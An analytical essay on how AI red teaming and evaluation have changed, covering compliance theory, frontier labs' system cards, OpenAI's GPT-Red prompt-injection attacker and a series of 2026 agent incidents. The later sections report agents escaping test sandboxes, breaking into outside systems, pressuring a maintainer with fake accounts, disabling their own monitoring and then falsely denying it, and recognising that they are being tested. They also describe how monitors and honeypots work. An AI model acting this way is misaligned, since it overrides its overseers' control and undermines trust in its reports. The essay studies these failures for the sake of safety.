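Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' procedures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when they had to decide something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive. Using the same data, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on a procedure without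 examining it. The difference was largest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

The link between deference and winning may not be entirely causal, because a judge who already believes the employer might cite its procedures as a further reason. Krieger and colleagues also cite research showing that some procedures helped. Employers with concrete goals, and someone to hold them to those goals, promoted more women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on the theory, argues that managerialization doesn't always harm equality, though market pressures and the way courts think often cause it to.

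### Could the same thing happen to red teaming?

Edelman's theory is about employment law, and applying it to red teaming is an inference, but some of the early steps it describes are easy to recognise. Law firms already advise companies on what to test. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) promotes a method for finding the legal and compliance risks of generative AI, and quotes Bloomberg Law, which lists bias, compliance, copyright and privacy as areas where companies could break the law.

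| Step in the theory | What it would look like in red teaming | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The law is vague | Companies decide what a red team test is | Strong in Texas, where the testing defence leaves the term undefined |
| Companies create procedures | They schedule tests and keep the reports | Some, from vendors' compliance templates and testers' accounts |
| Advisers say what the law needs | Lawyers recommend tests for legal risks | Direct, but from firms that sell the advice |
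| The procedures spread | Most companies buy much the same test | Weak; standards exist, but nobody has good figures on their use |
| Business aims replace legal ones | "Safety" comes to include the company's image | Some, in vendors' descriptions of their services |
| Courts accept the procedure | A judge treats a report as proof of care without asking what the team tested | None yet |

The theory is worrying because of its last step, in which judges accept weak tests, but that step is still missing. Until it happens, a company that buys a weak test is taking a risk. Texas may have gone part of the way by writing red-team testing into its law, although a company gains no defence under that law from a test that finds nothing.

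The Chinese keyword lists are the best evidence of compliance narrowing a test, but they don't fit the theory, because the officials who compiled them left companies little to interpret. A law can narrow testing either by being vague and letting companies choose what to look for, or by telling them exactly what to look for. A clearer definition would help with a vague law but could make the narrowing worse when the law is already a checklist.

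Researchers could look for the last step the way Edelman's team did. They would collect court opinions that mention red teaming and record whether each judge asked who the testers were, what they attacked and which harms they left out. There will probably be too few opinions for this for several years.

### Did new technology change the job?

The main rival explanation is that testers changed what they looked for because the systems changed. Software that replies in open-ended language can do harm without anyone breaking into it, and Ren and colleagues conclude that generative AI has significantly shifted the scope of red teaming. Many of the researchers Alvarado Garcia's team interviewed dated their field to ChatGPT's release in 2022. Microsoft's red team also expanded its work from security to include harmful content as its products changed. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang,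 Milton and colleagues, 2024) notes that the definition of red teaming changes with advances in several fields.

Few PhD students mentioned compliance, but this is unsurprising because they have no auditors or corporate customers. To separate the explanations, researchers need cases in which the rules changed but the technology did not, or the reverse.

| Question | If compliance demand is the cause | If new technology is the cause |
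|---|---|---|
| When do tests change? | When a law or contract takes effect | When products gain new abilities |
| Do similar products get the same tests in different places? | No, because the rules differ | Mostly yes |
| What happens after a repeal or delay? | Companies cut or postpone the tests | Little changes |
| When do companies test agents for misalignment? | When a law, insurer or customer asks | When they let agents do more without supervision |

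Colorado repealed its reward for finding and fixing discrimination in May 2026, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July. If compliance demand drives testing, companies that sell hiring software should have responded by cutting back or delaying their bias tests. The European delay is probably the better test of this, because Colorado's law never took effect. Researchers would need the companies' testing plans from before and after these changes, which companies rarely publish.

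Researchers who reuse an old dataset out of habit will keep testing for the same harms after the law and the technology have changed, which could hide both effects. The two main causes can also work together. For example, chatbots made insulting replies possible, and companies that feared bad publicity then helped pay for tests for them.

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about testing for agents that do the wrong thing when nobody is attacking them. New technology has already made this failure more important, so if technology alone determined what companies test, they should be adding tests for it wherever they use agents. If they add these tests only after a customer has lost money or an insurer has asked, outside demand determines which of the new dangers they test for.

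## What do frontier laboratories test for now, and do they call it red teaming?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report much more testing for catastrophic risk and misalignment in 2026 than in 2023 and 2024. They mostly call this testing "evaluation" or "assessment," so counting only what they label "red teaming" would miss most of it. They tend to use "red teaming" for attacks on a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection.

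The best public record of this testing is the system card, in which a developer describes a new model's risks and test results. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without one, despite its promises to governments (Fortune, 2025). Developers also decide what goes into a card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of cards from GPT-4 onwards, sensibly proposes judging them by whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim of safety, and then to the safeguards and the remaining risk.

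### OpenAI's tests, then and now

When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it used the term "red teamers" for the outside experts who explored weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, though it admitted that the term was causing confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the same subjects mostly under other names.

| What OpenAI tested | What it calls the work | One result |
|---|---|---|
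| Help with biological weapons | Capability evaluation | Astra scored 48% on finding errors in laboratory procedures; a strong human expert scored 36% |
| Cyberattacks | Capability evaluation | Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and broke into it without human guidance |
| Ability to speed up AI research | Capability evaluation | Astra solved 78% of a set of 41 real research bugs |
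| Misalignment | Alignment evaluation | Astra received about half as many serious flags as the previous model |
| Jailbreaks | Red teaming | Four outside firms found none that beat the safeguards and left the model able to do the harmful work |
| Prompt injection | Evaluation, using an automated red teamer | Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own hidden instructions |

The division isn't perfect. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for deception and sabotage in what OpenAI's card calls "red-team environments." The card also uses "cyber red-teaming" in the older computer-security sense, for a job that Astra can do for security staff. But most work on catastrophic risk now has another name. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) keeps biology, cyberattacks and self-improvement under the heading of capabilities.

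The tests have also become much harder. GPT-4's weapons testers compared the model with a search engine. For one of Astra's tests, academic researchers supplied unpublished measurements of how well three bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra had to predict the results that OpenAI had held back, which it could not have memorised. It scored 0.42, well below the 0.75 that OpenAI chose as a warning level after surveying 14 outside experts. OpenAI admits that such thresholds are difficult to set.

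For the browser test, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it any ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the browser version it had attacked turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official version. That result helped put Astra at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework, and it was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

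The largest change is in tests for misalignment. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself if it tried. OpenAI now also tests what its models tend to do. In one set of tests, it put models into simulated offices with email, web browsers and sales software. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy, but every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8 per cent of runs, and its successor, Astra, did so in 3.4 per cent.

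OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, had each model produce the next step, and used a monitoring system to flag misbehaviour. The system raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the Astra cases, a user had asked the model to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret key inside a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

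Astra often suspects it is being tested, which is an important weakness in these results. Apollo found signs of this suspicion in the model's written reasoning in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long the model could think. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. The company released it anyway, partly because results on the alignment tests had improved. An outsider can follow this argument, so the card does fairly well by the standard above. The argument is less convincing, though, because OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring partly on the basis of tests that the model could often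 recognise.

### Anthropic and Google

Feffer and colleagues counted Anthropic's testing of Claude 2 for national security risks as red teaming, but by March 2024, in its model card for Claude 3, Anthropic called its tests on biology, cyberattacks and autonomous replication "evaluations." It made this change well before the EU's duty to test took effect, so it probably didn't choose the word to comply with that duty.

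The Claude 3 card had no chapter on alignment. A later Anthropic card has a chapter called "Alignment assessment" and uses the heading "External Red Teaming" inside its section on prompt injection. Anthropic also now rates the overall risk from misalignment. It had judged this risk "very low" for Claude Fable 5, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. It raised the rating to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

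Some of this testing is still called red teaming. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of what developers had reported by July 2025, lists "expert red-teaming" by Deloitte among more than ten tests of whether Claude Opus 4 could help with biological or chemical weapons. Deloitte is best known for auditing and advising companies, so at least some firms that serve corporate clients also test for catastrophic risks. The table records no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1, so the growth at three American companies may not extend to the whole industry.

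Google used the word "evaluation" from the start of its published work on these risks. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind tested early Gemini models for persuasion and deception, cyberattacks, self-proliferation, and the ability to reason about themselves. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google assessed four kinds of severe risk and described its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

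Less than a year later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes at least 30 pages to loss of control, 15 to harmful manipulation, 12 to weapons and 7 to cyberattacks. Page counts show how much Google reported, not how well it tested, but it would be odd for a company to write so much about a risk it was quietly dropping. These are also the four risks that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are told to assess. Google was working on most of them before the Code existed, so the match may only mean that the Code's drafters knew what laboratories were doing.

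| Company | Amount of testing reported since 2023–24 | Label for tests of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Grew | Changed from "red teaming" to "evaluation" |
| Anthropic | Grew, with a new chapter on alignment | Mostly changed by March 2024 |
| Google | Grew, especially on loss of control | "Evaluation" or "assessment" throughout |

### Did everyday harms lose ground?

The better-documented decline at laboratories is in reporting on everyday harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and had declined over time in some areas, including bias and environmental impact. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

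The researchers also interviewed developers, who often gave low priority to disclosures that only they could make, such as where their training data came from, unless the information helped sell the model or satisfy a regulator. This suggests that commercial and legal pressure keeps some everyday subjects in the reports, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint about corporate money. But a developer can test for bias without publishing the results, so the study doesn't show that laboratories stopped testing for it.

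Frontier laboratories still test for some everyday harms. OpenAI tested Astra on self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance and sexual content for users under 18, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a separate section for a mental health benchmark. Anthropic covers child safety, suicide, political bias and elections. Texas and other plaintiffs have sued AI companies over several of these subjects. The lawsuits may help explain why these subjects get so much coverage, but so might the fact that over a billion people, some of them children, now talk to these models.

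### GPT-Red

The most ambitious project that OpenAI calls red teaming is a model trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection (*GPT-Red*, 15 July 2026). Much like a human red teamer, the model pursues a goal by sending an attack, looking at how the target responds, and trying again.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which GPT-Red attacks a varied group of defenders and both sides learn at the same time. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a failure, for example by getting an agent to send a private file to a stranger. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't win by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new methods. This helps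 with a problem Perez and colleagues had in 2022, when their question-writing model kept repeating one successful trick.

By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI set it against. It found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers. OpenAI also tested it on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

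The purpose is to produce attacks for training. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A model trained against one attacker ought to do well against that attacker, so results from outsiders are more informative. According to OpenAI, Gray Swan got at least one attack through Astra's defences in 15 tries in about 8.5 per cent of scenarios. If each try had the 0.21 per cent chance of success that OpenAI measured with its own attacks, and the tries were independent, the figure would be about 3 per cent. Gray Swan's attacks were different and probably harder, but a company that plans to connect an agent to its bank account should give more weight to the 8.5 per cent figure.

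Leaked files and unauthorised purchases are what corporate customers fear, so GPT-Red seems to support the complaint. Two days after OpenAI announced it, Schmidt and Xu (2026) predicted in *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone*, an analysis for the research firm Gartner, that suppliers with robust automated red teaming would "earn trust and stay compliant." OpenAI's own explanation is technical: agents read material from strangers, who can use it to influence them. Both explanations can be true, since a customer has no reason to worry about prompt injection until it has an agent.

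The method has also moved towards more serious harms. For Astra, OpenAI used attackers such as GPT-Red to write jailbreaks about biology, violence and cyberattacks. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being changed. The searches took more than 700,000 hours of computing time, or about 80 years on a single chip.

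As OpenAI describes it, GPT-Red can't find an agent that goes wrong by itself. Its reward comes from making another model fail, so it has no role when a model would fail on an ordinary task anyway.

### Agents outside their instructions

Around the time OpenAI announced GPT-Red, some of its models failed in this way. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes how in July GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model got past the security around a test. They reached the public internet and got into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as well as customers' systems at other companies.

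The models had been working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model receives a known software flaw and must write an attack that retrieves hidden text. OpenAI traced the breach to the hardest of these exercises. It attributes such misbehaviour mostly to models that try too hard to finish a task and treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. If so, a customer who tested the finished product might have seen nothing wrong.

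Other cases came to light over the following months:

- Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.
- In June an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).
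- In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Fortune reported that OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. The Hugging Face and Mythos cases happened in tests of hacking skill, where the models were told to attack something and lacked some of the usual safeguards. The two monitoring cases are less dramatic but closer to ordinary use, because the instructions were routine.

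### How the incidents changed the tests

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test based on it. The company took the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a second flag somewhere the model had no permission to attack. This flag is a honeypot, a trap that looks like an easy target, and the model should leave it alone however often it fails at the real problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the trap in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never attacked the trap, and it solved the real problem in 1.3 per cent of runs.

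OpenAI did not build training exercises to imitate this test, though it penalised cheating in other tasks. It warns that a score of zero on two planted targets is weak evidence about other situations. The company repeated the test in October for GPT-6.1 Terra.

Britain's AI Security Institute similarly tested Astra for the kind of attack Mythos had carried out, giving it difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by writing malicious code for someone else's project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. The institute couldn't tell how much of this behavior came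 from Astra guessing that the setting was fake.

The EU's duty to test had applied since August 2025, and signatories to the Code were already expected to look at loss of control and at what models tend to do. Yet OpenAI built the honeypot test only after July 2026, when its own models had broken into another company's systems. The accident prompted a test that the general legal duty had not. It also embarrassed OpenAI publicly, so concern for its reputation may have sped up the work, this time towards misalignment.

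### A model that failed its alignment tests

Alignment tests stopped a release in September 2026, which none of the six early exercises had done. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

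OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is the clearest sign that laboratories' work on misalignment is more than paperwork. A delay costs a company money, and OpenAI's competitors had strong models on sale. However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and after a summer of incidents it had a lot to lose from another one. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and outsiders can't easily check how much safer it is than the shelved model.

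Tests more often lead to repairs. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one in unusual detail. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October. With its outer safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, including one that refused every such request. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the repair strengthened a second line of defence.

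Attacks on safeguards have had similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product or train its filters further. SecureBio calls its work an assessment, and the institute's work included manual red teaming, but in both cases an outsider found a vulnerability and the developer fixed it.

### Would a corporate test have caught these failures?

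An ordinary corporate test would probably have missed most of the incidents, because such a test begins with someone attacking the system. In the cases from 2026, the agents had a legitimate task and chose a bad way of doing it. To catch the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, a tester would have had to give them routine work, leave the monitoring within their reach, and check afterwards whether it was still on. Some commercial tests, such as AIUC-1's checks on tool calls, come close to this.

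Even a company that tested its agent on ordinary tasks could easily miss serious misbehaviour, because it is rare. Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks come to about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, a bank would have to watch its agent do about 4,800 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing serious misbehaviour at least once. If the bank tried 300 routine requests, the chance would be about 17 per cent.

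Harder test conditions, like those in OpenAI's simulated offices, can reduce the number of runs needed. The company filled the offices with vague instructions and confusing permissions, so even Astra went wrong in 3.4 per cent of runs, and at that rate about 90 runs would be enough. (The comparison is rough because the two tests don't count quite the same failures.) A bank could write refund requests in which the rules conflict, or in which the only quick solution is one the agent has no permission to use. It would learn how the agent fails, but not how often it fails in normal use.

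A confirmation rule takes even less effort to add. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to get the user's approval before certain actions, its rate of bad outcomes in the simulated offices fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. With the same rule, Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent.

### Are buyers and regulators asking for it?

There is some sign that suppliers expect customers to care about misalignment. OpenAI now monitors Astra for it whenever customers let the model use tools, except through one older interface. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security staff. But OpenAI describes the monitoring as an extension of the system it built for its own employees' use, and doesn't report that customers had asked for it. It also warns that the monitor can miss misbehaviour or act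 too late.

Good evidence about buyers is hard to find. Gartner's advice in July was about automated attacks, and the sellers described earlier mostly treat a misbehaving agent as a hijacked one. A change in what customers want would probably take months to appear in contracts and standards, so its absence there by December is only weak evidence that demand hasn't changed.

Governments have moved faster, at least in their proposals. The Australian prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable," and the government began planning tighter rules. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. That liability would create a legal reason to test for misalignment, which the Texas and Colorado laws never did. But because it would fall on developers, a bank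 that runs someone else's model would have little new reason to test its own agent.
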